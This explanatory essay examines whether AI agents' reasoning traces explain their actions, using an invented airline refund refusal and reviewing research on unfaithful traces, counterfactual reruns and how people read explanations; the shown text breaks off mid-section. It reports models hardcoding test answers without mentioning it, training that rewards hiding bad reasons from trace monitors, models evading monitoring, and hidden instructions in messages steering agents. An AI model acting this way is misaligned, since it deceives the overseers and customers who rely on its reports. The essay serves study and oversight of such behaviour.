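*CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The paper disputes that assumption, partly because traces can be unfaithful.

Experiments show that a trace can leave out a hint that changed the answer, and that a model can write a justification for a choice that researchers forced on it. But traces may still sometimes reveal what produced an action. In the file experiment, swapping the trace changed what the agent did, while swapping the facts had little effect. Whether a trace explains an action therefore has to be established for each kind of task.

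Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University goes further, arguing that these intermediate words need not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Extra text might improve a model's answers simply by giving it more computation. Some earlier studies that Mouseli and Moayedi cite found that meaningless filler can sometimes replace reasoning. In their own experiment, neither filler nor fluent reasoning written for a different history could replace it, so the content mattered there. The group's warning still applies, however, because changing the sentences a reader would have taken as the reason almost never changed the action.

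METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defends a more limited use of traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad on which the model works, not as the model's report on its own thinking, and asking whether the scratchpad contains enough to monitor the model. METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

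There is a theoretical reason to expect such a result. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one and the model must decide when to stop. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive operations before it produces the next token. To search for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent that reconciles forty invoices therefore probably has to write out much of its work.

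But this argument covers only tasks the model can't do without writing out steps. Even then, the steps may be unreadable or leave out something that influenced the model. METR's finding is about detecting that a model used a clue. A monitor can do that without being able to identify which of several reasons was decisive, which a customer or a court may ask.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests themselves. It argues that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation should not be expected to translate neatly into a step-by-step narrative. This is a fair defence of traces in general, since every explanation leaves things out, but it is weak when the omitted item decided the case. The passenger lost her refund because the agent took no account of her insurance, and an explanation that omits this does not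 explain the decision to her, however accurate the rest of it is.

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had poker agents state their reasons in a fixed format before each move, then compared these reasons with the move and with facts of the game such as the odds. Before the shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with both. In the more complex later stages, more of them contained contradictions, implausible claims or omissions. This is compatible with the view that traces are more informative on hard tasks, because the comparison did not test whether the stated reasons produced the moves. If an agent miscalculates its odds and bets accordingly, its reason is wrong but did produce the bet. On hard tasks, then, an agent may depend more on its reasoning even though that reasoning contains more mistakes.

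### How training can make a trace less informative

Providers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often depends only on the result. Jia and colleagues show that such a reward can be enough to teach a model shortcuts that its reasoning doesn't mention. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was correct three times out of four. The model increasingly followed the hint, even when the hint was wrong, but seldom mentioned it.

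The same thing happened with models trained to repair faulty code. The models often wrote a table of answers to the tests they could see instead of fixing the program. They passed almost all of those tests, but only about a third of the hidden ones. Their reasoning almost never mentioned the table.

Rewarding an agent for traces that look good puts a different pressure on what it writes in them. Suppose a provider trains an airline agent with a reward of 1 for closing a case without paying a refund, and deducts 0.5 if a checker finds in the trace that the agent wants to keep refunds down.

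| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pays the refund | 0 |
| Refuses and writes down its real reason | 0.5 |
| Refuses and writes down something harmless | 1 |

The provider wanted to discourage bad refusals, but the highest reward goes to a bad refusal with a clean trace. Training can't directly distinguish an agent that has stopped acting on a bad reason from one that has only stopped writing it down. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this risk in 2025. A company runs the same risk if it fine-tunes an agent on traces its compliance staff liked. The company will have less reason to trust the traces, even though they will probably become more reassuring.

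Training can also make traces more informative. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed which parts of the text the model learned from. In their most stable method, only the reasoning contributed directly to the update. The models still cheated on the coding tests, but wrote about it in their traces much more often. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, a model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often as a conventionally trained one, but was far more likely to reveal it. This helps anyone who has to explain a decision, even though the decisions themselves were no better. The researchers used models of at most 12 billion parameters, and a deployer cannot apply the method to a model it rents.

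The most capable models may be getting harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease" in its monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability means how well a reader of the trace, usually another model, can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and judged Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

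These results show that a newer model can be more capable and yet have less informative traces, so a company that has tested how well an agent's reasoning matches its actions should repeat the test when it changes models. The results do not show that the traces of an airline's refund agent are deceptive, because that agent has no instruction to evade anyone.

Model architecture can also affect how much reasoning appears in the trace. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern about looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times before producing the next token. The researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. A model that can repeat its layers has less need to write down intermediate steps, so there is less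 theoretical reason to expect hard tasks to leave a readable trace.

### Reading the model's activations

If the text is unreliable, an obvious alternative is to look inside the model. Probes can detect information that the model has not written down. Researchers can also use activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Mouseli and Moayedi ran their model on a history in which a file was unlocked, and replaced some of the activations with those from a history in which it was locked. They then calculated how much of the difference between the two outputs this restored:

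*R* = (*x*patched − *x*unlocked) / (*x*locked − *x*unlocked)

Here *x* is the measured output, such as how likely the model was to move the file. A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference.

The experiment compared the model's answer when asked whether the file was locked with its tendency to move the file. The answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question. The action depended much more on activations across the earlier history, where replacing them restored up to 57% of the difference in Qwen3-8B. The model was using different parts of its input to answer a question about a fact and to act on that fact. This is a strong reason to distrust after-the-fact accounts. If the airline's agent correctly answers that the passenger was insured, that does not show that the insurance played any part in the refusal.

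Reading the text could not have revealed this. But activations are easy to overinterpret, because information a probe finds in them may have no influence on the action. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations how firmly their model preferred a move. But when they changed the activations to steer it towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with a random change of the same size. Jia and Mu built a probe that appeared to classify their model's behaviour with 99.9% accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from faulty labels, and it fell to 75% after they corrected them.

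Most deployers cannot use these methods because hosted models return text but not activations. An airline that runs an open-weight model can access the activations, but it would still need specialists, a large set of labelled runs and new probes for each version of the model. More detailed methods, which trace the computation from one internal component to the next, take a lot of labour and cover only individual examples. Even then, the airline would have evidence about particular steps but no account of the mechanism behind the whole run.

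The provider could carry out such an analysis on request, but the airline could not check it. With any model, hosted or open, the airline can change a fact in the case and see whether the agent decides differently.

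## Testing a reason by rerunning the case with one fact changed

The airline can give its agent the same refund request again with one fact changed, such as the age of the booking, and see whether it still refuses. This requires the records of the original run and a model that the provider has not withdrawn, but no access to the model's internals. The rerun can test the agent's stated reason and show how different data would have changed the outcome. In a profiling case, the Court of Justice said that showing this could be enough to explain a decision.

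### Setting up the test

The airline decides which outcomes to count before running the test, because if it chose them after seeing the results, it could easily pick the ones that suited it. Here it counts whether the agent refuses the refund, which software can read from the tool calls and the final message. Shah (2026), who presents a tool for such tests in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers fixed rules like this to a model judge. Asking for a doctor's note or passing the case to staff needs a separate category.

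Next, the airline copies the case into a test environment, using the instructions, message, settings and model version from the log. It also has to replace the live tools, or 50 reruns might pay 50 real refunds. The simplest replacement returns the output recorded in the original run. But if the agent looks up the passenger's travel history only in a rerun, there is no recorded output to return. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore asks for an explicit rule for calls with no recorded output. The airline could answer them from a small simulated database, or stop the run and count it as unresolved. It also has to reset the environment after each run so that refunds from one run don't appear in the next.

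*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation comes from the model. The experiment kept the model's usual settings to measure agents as companies use them, and the airline should do the same.

The airline can start the test from the passenger's message or from the disputed step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change, so its method keeps the earlier steps fixed and edits only what the model sees at one decision. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result and replays the run from that step. The airline could likewise edit the booking record and replay the run from just after the look-up. Changing the passenger's message requires a full rerun, because every other step came after it. In either case, the original and altered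 versions must start from the same point.

The airline also needs to rerun the case several times with nothing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call for this control in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* because a copy of a case may not behave like the live one. If the agent refused in only 5 of 50 unchanged reruns, either the real refusal was unusual or the copy is faulty. The airline can also run all the versions in random order, so that any change on the provider's side during the test affects them all.

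### Identical runs with different results

A language model chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose the most probable token, the text often varies between runs of the same prompt.

Khatchadourian gave agents 50 invented compliance alerts to escalate, dismiss or investigate. With the temperature set to zero, Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same decision in all three runs on 68% of the alerts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, running locally, made the same decision in all eight runs on 86%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's decisions never varied. The software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read a decision, so some of the variation may only reflect formatting.

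The percentages for three and eight runs are not comparable. If an agent makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* runs all agree is:

0.9*ᵏ* + 0.1*ᵏ*

This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the agent is the same.

Shah attributes the variation at temperature zero partly to providers processing requests in batches, because the size of a batch can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that choice. In repeated tests of coding agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that a temperature of zero never reduced the variation between evaluations and sometimes increased it. Deployers may not be able to set the temperature on some current models.

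Average results are often steadier than individual decisions. *MemCode* (2026) reports six repeats of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero, in which the number of correct answers varied by at most 13. Two of the runs differed by only one correct answer in total, but scores in some categories rose while another fell, so more than one answer must have changed. A company can therefore have a stable error rate and still be unable to predict what its agent will do for a particular customer.

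A decision isn't necessarily sound because the agent repeats it. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent may keep reaching the same decision because it overlooks the same fact every time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 research questions ten times each. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took almost the same steps each time and its usual answer was wrong.

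### Invented results for the refund case

Suppose the airline runs the original case and three altered versions 50 times each. These counts are invented:

| Version | Refusals in 50 runs | Difference from the original | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 46 | – | – |
| Booking made 20 hours ago | 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Insurance repeated in the passenger's message | 9 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
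| An earlier complaint removed from her file | 44 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |

If *p*₀ is the share of refusals in the original case, *p*₁ the share in the altered one and *n* the number of runs of each, then:

difference: *d* = *p*₀ − *p*₁

95% interval: *d* ± 1.96 × √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*]

For the newer booking, *d* is 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86. The square root is about 0.051, so the interval extends 0.10 on either side. This formula is rough when a share is close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which handles such cases better, gives 0.71 to 0.92 and leads to the same conclusion.

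Making the booking newer removes nearly all the refusals, so the agent's stated reason passes the test. But repeating the insurance in the message also removes most of them, even though it was already in the booking record. The agent can evidently apply the illness rule when the insurance is in the message, but usually fails to when it is only in the record. This problem did not appear in the agent's reasoning. The idea for the first change came from the trace, and the idea for the second came from comparing the refund policy with the log.

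Removing the insurance from the booking record would have been a weaker test. The agent already refuses in 92% of runs, so refusals could rise by at most eight percentage points, and 50 runs would probably be too few to detect a rise that small.

The result for the complaint settles nothing. The interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect of 16 points, so the airline cannot claim that the complaint made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points, it would need this many runs of each version:

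*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *d*²

= 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. Even specialists can be too optimistic about how small a difference they can detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that an early draft of their experiment plan gave the detectable difference as four to five points, when the formula gave eight to ten.

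Mehta puts the cost of three runs of a short research task at $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. At that rate, 1,760 runs would cost about $18 to $88. This is a small cost if the airline suspects that its agent penalises people who complain, since a four-percentage-point effect would mean 400 extra refusals in 10,000 similar requests. The airline should still be selective about which facts it tests, because among 20 facts that have no effect, about one will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance.

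### Joint causes and decisive steps

The first two differences add up to 1.60, which is more than the original refusal rate of 0.92, so they cannot be shares of the blame. The refusal needed both an old booking and a failure to use the insurance. Removing either one therefore prevents most refusals, which makes each look almost fully responsible.

Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory on which the SHAP scores described earlier are also based. It averages each cause's effect over the situations in which the other is present and absent. The airline would need a fourth altered version, with a 20-hour-old booking and the insurance repeated in the message. If the agent refused in 2 of 50 of those runs, again an invented count, the shares would be:

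age of the booking: ½ × [(0.92 − 0.06) + (0.18 − 0.04)] = 0.50

unused insurance: ½ × [(0.92 − 0.18) + (0.06 − 0.04)] = 0.38

These shares add up to 0.88, the difference between having both causes and having neither. An engineer comparing many possible causes may find them useful. They are less useful to the passenger, because only the unused insurance, not the old booking, was a fault in the agent.

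In longer runs, an investigator may also want to know at which step the agent went wrong. In Shah's example, a customer tricks an agent into paying a refund by hiding an instruction in a message. The call to the refund tool only carries out a decision made one step earlier. To find that step, Shah's software goes back to each step, lets the model choose again with nothing changed, and continues from there. Choosing again at an early step also changes all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. The method found the right answers in simulated runs with known causes, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated it on only two artificial models.

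### Agents that act without the evidence

The agent's failure to use a record it had looked up may be common. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use evidence in 656 invented cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two kinds of surrounding software, for a total of ten configurations. In 131 of the cases, the agent had to establish certain facts and then take exactly one action. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, it had to check that the charge really was a duplicate. Ordinary code scored the logs, and an agent could fail by paying the right refund before making that check.

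The configurations fully succeeded in 38% to 67% of all cases. In single-action runs where the agent acted, it did so before completing the required checks 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the configuration. Once agents had the evidence, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, so choosing and carrying out the action was rarely the hard part.

To test whether the agents depended on the evidence, the researchers changed it in 43 of the single-action cases, using only three of the ten configurations (those with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash). When they made one decisive record unavailable, the share of cases in which the agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points. The record therefore affected the agents' decisions, but they still acted in about half the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they did, they had called the tool that should have supplied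 the missing record. A log entry showing that an agent looked up a record is therefore poor evidence that the agent relied on it.

The agents reacted more strongly to a record that ruled the action out. In the 22 cases where the researchers could construct one, such a record reduced actions by 55 to 70 points.

The researchers then kept the decisive record unavailable and varied what else the agent read. In one version, they showed the agent the relevant tool responses. In another, the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

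| Cases in which the agent acted, out of 43 | Record missing | Tool responses presented | Requester claims the record is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 |

The reassurance made all three agents much less willing to act, the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps it drew their attention to the gap, but the experiment does not show why. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. A company could easily have guessed wrong about how its agent would respond to either sentence, which is a good reason to run the test.

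Lin and colleagues also compared how well agents judge a proposed action with how well they act. On the same 100 cases, three configurations correctly approved a proposed action 95% to 99% of the time when they had all the evidence, but succeeded 28% to 52% of the time when they had to find the evidence and act. A more balanced comparison supplied the proposed action both times and included actions the agents should reject. The gap was then 5 to 13 points in six of eight configurations, 22 points in another, and reversed in the last. As in the locked-file experiment, an agent's correct answer about a case is poor evidence of what it relied on when it acted.

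These experiments used invented tasks, and the researchers ran most altered cases only once per configuration. They show how the agents tend to behave across different cases, while the airline's 50 reruns show how its agent tends to behave in a single case.

### When the test differs from the live case

Changing one fact often changes others. If the airline edits only the booking time, the booking may now come after the payment in the same record, and the agent may react to the contradiction. If the airline also changes the payment time, it has changed two facts. Repeating the insurance in the passenger's message also makes the message longer and presents a database entry as a customer's claim. To check whether this affects the result, the airline could instead repeat an irrelevant fact, such as her seat number. If refusals fall just as much, the insurance did not cause the drop.

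The rerun also has to use the same software around the model as the original run, because an employee who pastes the case into a chat window is testing a different agent. In Lin and colleagues' single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs with one kind of software and 29% with the other.

Copies of a system can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a simulated environment in 24 states and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. The environment's tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. Five copies of the same state always behaved identically, yet they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher. The copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved that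 too, all 24 matched. The final score was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

In another environment, the software kept using an older copy of the database in memory after the database was restored, and gave no warning. The airline should therefore compare its unaltered reruns with the original log, and check that the agent received the edited fact in each altered run.

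The model may have changed since the original run, even if its name has not. Khatchadourian warns that the short names used for locally run models do not identify a fixed set of weights. Running a new batch of the unaltered case can reveal a change. If the agent refused in 46 of 50 runs in March and 20 of 50 in June, the June tests no longer describe the agent that refused the passenger. Finding the same refusal rate would be reassuring but would not prove that the model is the same.

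### What caused the disputed refusal

The reruns show what the agent tends to do, but the passenger had only one run. Suppose each of the 50 original runs is paired with a run that has the same chance events but a 20-hour-old booking. The agent refuses in 46 of the original runs and 3 of the paired runs. At most 3 of the 46 refusals would still have happened with the newer booking, so at least 43 of them, or 93%, depended on the booking's age. By the same reasoning, at least 37 of the 46, or 80%, depended on the agent not using the insurance in the record.

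If the disputed run was typical, both factors very probably contributed to it. The shares are estimated from only 50 runs, however, so the true shares could be somewhat lower.

By the same argument, between 2 and 6 of the 46 refusals depended on the complaint, because the agent still refused in 44 runs without it. The complaint hardly affects the overall refusal rate, but it could still have decided this passenger's case. More reruns would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether her refusal was one of those few.

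Settling that would require replaying her run exactly, with the same chance events and only one fact changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish this from showing that two sets of runs have similar results overall, which is enough for a claim about tendencies. When they sent identical requests to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, with the same seed (a number meant to fix the random choices), it reproduced none of four responses. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. An airline with an open-weight model might therefore be able to replay the original run exactly. But changing a fact leads the model to write different text, and the same random numbers then no longer correspond to the same choices. Shah considers this problem unsolved.

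Here the reasoning trace has an advantage over the reruns because it comes from the disputed run itself. If the trace mentioned the passenger's earlier complaint, the airline would have reason to suspect that hers was one of the few refusals the complaint caused. It could then take the reruns whose traces also mention the complaint, restart them from just before that mention with the complaint removed, and see whether the agent pays.

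## Deciding what to show customers and staff

After the reruns, the airline has a log, some form of reasoning text, an account of events and a table of test results. Sending all of this to anyone would not be useful. The passenger has to decide whether to accept the refusal, and an employee may have to decide whether to confirm it. The airline should show them information that helps them decide correctly, which is different from persuading them. Several experiments have measured this difference.

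### How explanations change what readers accept

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers planned five groups of 25 people, which differed only in what was shown with the answer.

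| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the acceptance of right answers at 60.9% with no explanation and 76.0% with the trace.)

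Readers of the trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. The paper claims something else. It calls traces "persuasive but not informative" and says that they significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Its measure of false trust is:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By the researchers' own measure, false trust was lower among people who read the trace. Half the answers were wrong, so the rate was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3% with no explanation and 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0) = 41.9% with the trace.

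The study's significance tests do not support the claim either, because they compare each group only with the readers who saw arguments for and against, and never compare the trace with no explanation. Compared with that group, readers of the one-sided argument had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% interval 1.1 to 2.7). Readers of the trace had 1.4 times the odds, but the interval of 0.9 to 2.2 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The study therefore gives some evidence against one-sided justifications but very little against traces.

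This offers little reassurance to a company that wants to send traces to customers, though, because the trace seems to have done nothing to stop people from accepting wrong refusals. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal loses her money, whereas if she rejects a correct one, the airline only has to review her case again.

Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have described how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction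 could easily pick the wrong ones.

### Errors that readers miss

Staff preferences may be no better a guide. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. The most popular format, chosen by 26% of participants, was a plan followed by its execution, while 22% preferred plain step-by-step reasoning. Yet participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in the step-by-step format and only 57.1% in the plan-based one. They most often named a third format, which splits the problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors. They found 90.5% of the errors in that format, but also reported errors in 20.8% of its correct traces, compared with 7.7% for the step-by-step format.

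Some of these differences are small. The gap in popularity is 13 people against 11, and the false alarms probably amount to 5 in 24 readings against 2 in 26. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to dismiss, although the formats came from different prompts, so they also differed in wording and length. An airline choosing a display for its staff should plant errors in it and count how many the staff find.

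The refund agent's error was an omission, which seems to be the hardest kind to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short scenario was acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had removed a step from some of the reasoning and added a contradiction or an invented detail to some of the rest. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also reported an error in flawless reasoning 15.5% of the time, so the real detection rate for omissions is probably lower than 39%.

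People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 3.2 from people who had read flawless reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave it 2.0. Participants also detected fewer errors when the wording was more confident. They caught 40.5% with words such as "definitely" and "clear" added, 47.0% with the original wording, and 50.4% with words such as "might". The confident wording had no measurable effect on reported trust, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the drop in detection.

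Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. But that does not justify leaving out the airline's second refund rule, which a passenger who has never read the policy could not guess.

A model that checks outgoing explanations needs a precise question, as do the judges of runs described earlier. When asked a general question about errors, the researchers' model found 31% of the omissions. When the prompt described the types of error to look for, it found 79%, without an increase in false alarms.

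### From exam questions to service decisions

Participants in these experiments could see the whole question and had no personal interest in a particular answer. A passenger who has been refused a refund wants the refusal to be wrong, so she will probably read it more critically. She also knows that she is ill and insured, but not that these facts entitle her to a refund. An employee can check the policy and the booking record, which would settle the matter, but she may have a hundred cases to get through and approve most of them out of habit.

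The experiments are therefore good evidence that readers can like or trust an explanation without being able to find its errors. The airline cannot use the experiments to estimate what share of its wrong refusals customers will accept.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* by Arunkumar V (2026) studies explanations of denied requests, though it doesn't test them on readers. In one example, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

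The study states exactly when an explanation avoids this. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let *C* be the facts the explanation cites that the applicant could change. Acting on the explanation can succeed only if:

*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

In words, *C* must include at least one fact from every set. Here *R*₁ is the assets, *R*₂ is the home, and *C* contains only the assets.

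Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models for cases under seven sets of rules on benefits and computer access. In 92% to 99% of cases where several reasons applied, the best commercial models cited enough of them for the applicant to succeed by acting on the explanation. Some small open models did so in fewer than half. Models asked to judge whether the cited reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An airline that needs both a doctor's note and a claim form should check whether following each refusal letter would work, because a letter that mentions only the note will lead to a second refusal.

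### What people need to approve an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to staff. In it, 80 volunteers each approved or rejected 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which breached the user's instructions. In one case, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request gives no hint of a problem because the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

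| Shown to the reviewer | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

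In the sentence on the combined effect, reviewers read that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data and would now send it to the auditor, but not that this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from the earlier steps, which gave reviewers more facts. The extra gain from the sentence is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

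None of the four displays included a reasoning trace. Hossain and colleagues took the facts from a recorder that does not use the agent's own account of its actions, so reviewers caught most of the unsafe actions without reading any reasoning. The experiment did not test whether a trace would have helped them. A trace might have exposed the hidden instructions or contained a persuasive argument for obeying them.

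In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) found that a focus on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify relying on the agent too much. Hossain and colleagues add that a design from those studies helped people find errors faster but raised their false confidence.

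### Whether to disclose the trace

A serious argument for showing customers the trace is that the company otherwise decides what they learn about the decision. Suppose the trace of an airline's refusal contains the line "she complained last year, so be strict". The airline would have a strong reason to leave that line out of its letter, and the passenger could use it to contest the refusal. Reruns can miss such an influence, so the line may be the only sign of it.

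Writing in Verdict, the chief legal officer of Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, argues that employees should see an AI agent's "chain of thought" or the knowledge sources it used, rather than have to guess at its logic. According to Zendesk's own research, 72% of UK customer-experience leaders consider it very important or mission-critical that AI systems can show their reasoning. The figure measures what managers want, and Zendesk has a commercial interest in the subject. The article also treats the chain of thought and the sources as interchangeable, but in the refund case only the sources (the booking record and the policy) would let the employee find the mistake.

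One of several reasons not to forward a trace to a customer is that it may expose other people's private information. In *Leaky Thoughts* by Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), the traces of models working as personal agents frequently contained sensitive user data, and the models leaked more of it when they reasoned for longer. If the passenger had booked with a colleague, the trace might discuss the colleague's passport or payment card.

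Traces can also reveal security details and fraud rules. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that models often repeated confidential instructions and passwords in their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to unauthorized users, but often did so in its reasoning summaries, so even a provider's short summary may be unsafe to forward. If the airline checks claims of illness only above €200, a fraudster who saw that limit in a trace would know to claim €200 or less.

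Traces can also reveal the agent's guesses about people. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports cases in which a sensitive conclusion about someone appeared in the trace but not in the answer. An airline's agent could write that a passenger is probably pregnant, or probably lying, and then drop the idea. The passenger would be right to object to such a line. The airline should rerun the case without the facts that prompted the guess, because the guess may have influenced the decision even though the agent dropped it.

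Length is also an obstacle. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found raw traces harder to understand than summaries or after-the-fact explanations. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) found raw traces demanding to check and preferred an interactive display that showed how the steps connected. Such a display might suit an investigator, but it is unlikely to suit a customer asking about one refused refund.

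A company that shortened and tidied up its reasoning traces for customers would be showing them text that looks like live reasoning but was written afterwards. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used this kind of text in its study because Gemini's full reasoning was considered too long for participants to read. A model turned the reasoning into a short first-person text with three reasons, written as if the AI were working things out in the moment.

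Removing only the sensitive passages is more honest, but someone has to read each trace first, and the company still decides what the customer sees. If customers read traces, the company also has a reason to train its agents to write agreeable ones, which would have the effect described earlier.

On balance, the airline should not routinely send traces to customers. It should search them for any factor that the policy gives no role in the decision, such as an earlier complaint, test whether that factor affected the outcome, and tell the customer what it found. If a customer disputes the explanation, the airline should let an independent reviewer read the full trace. These steps do not limit any legal right the customer has to her own data in the trace.

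### Three replies to the passenger

Suppose the airline runs an open-weight model and so has the full trace, and the passenger writes back to ask why it refused her refund. It could send her an extract:

> Booked yesterday at 08:02, request today at 14:02, so 30 hours. Refund window is 24 hours. Outside the window. Refuse politely.

The extract contains no hint of a second rule, so she would probably conclude that the airline was right. It also leaves out what she can do next.

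The airline could ask the agent to explain itself instead:

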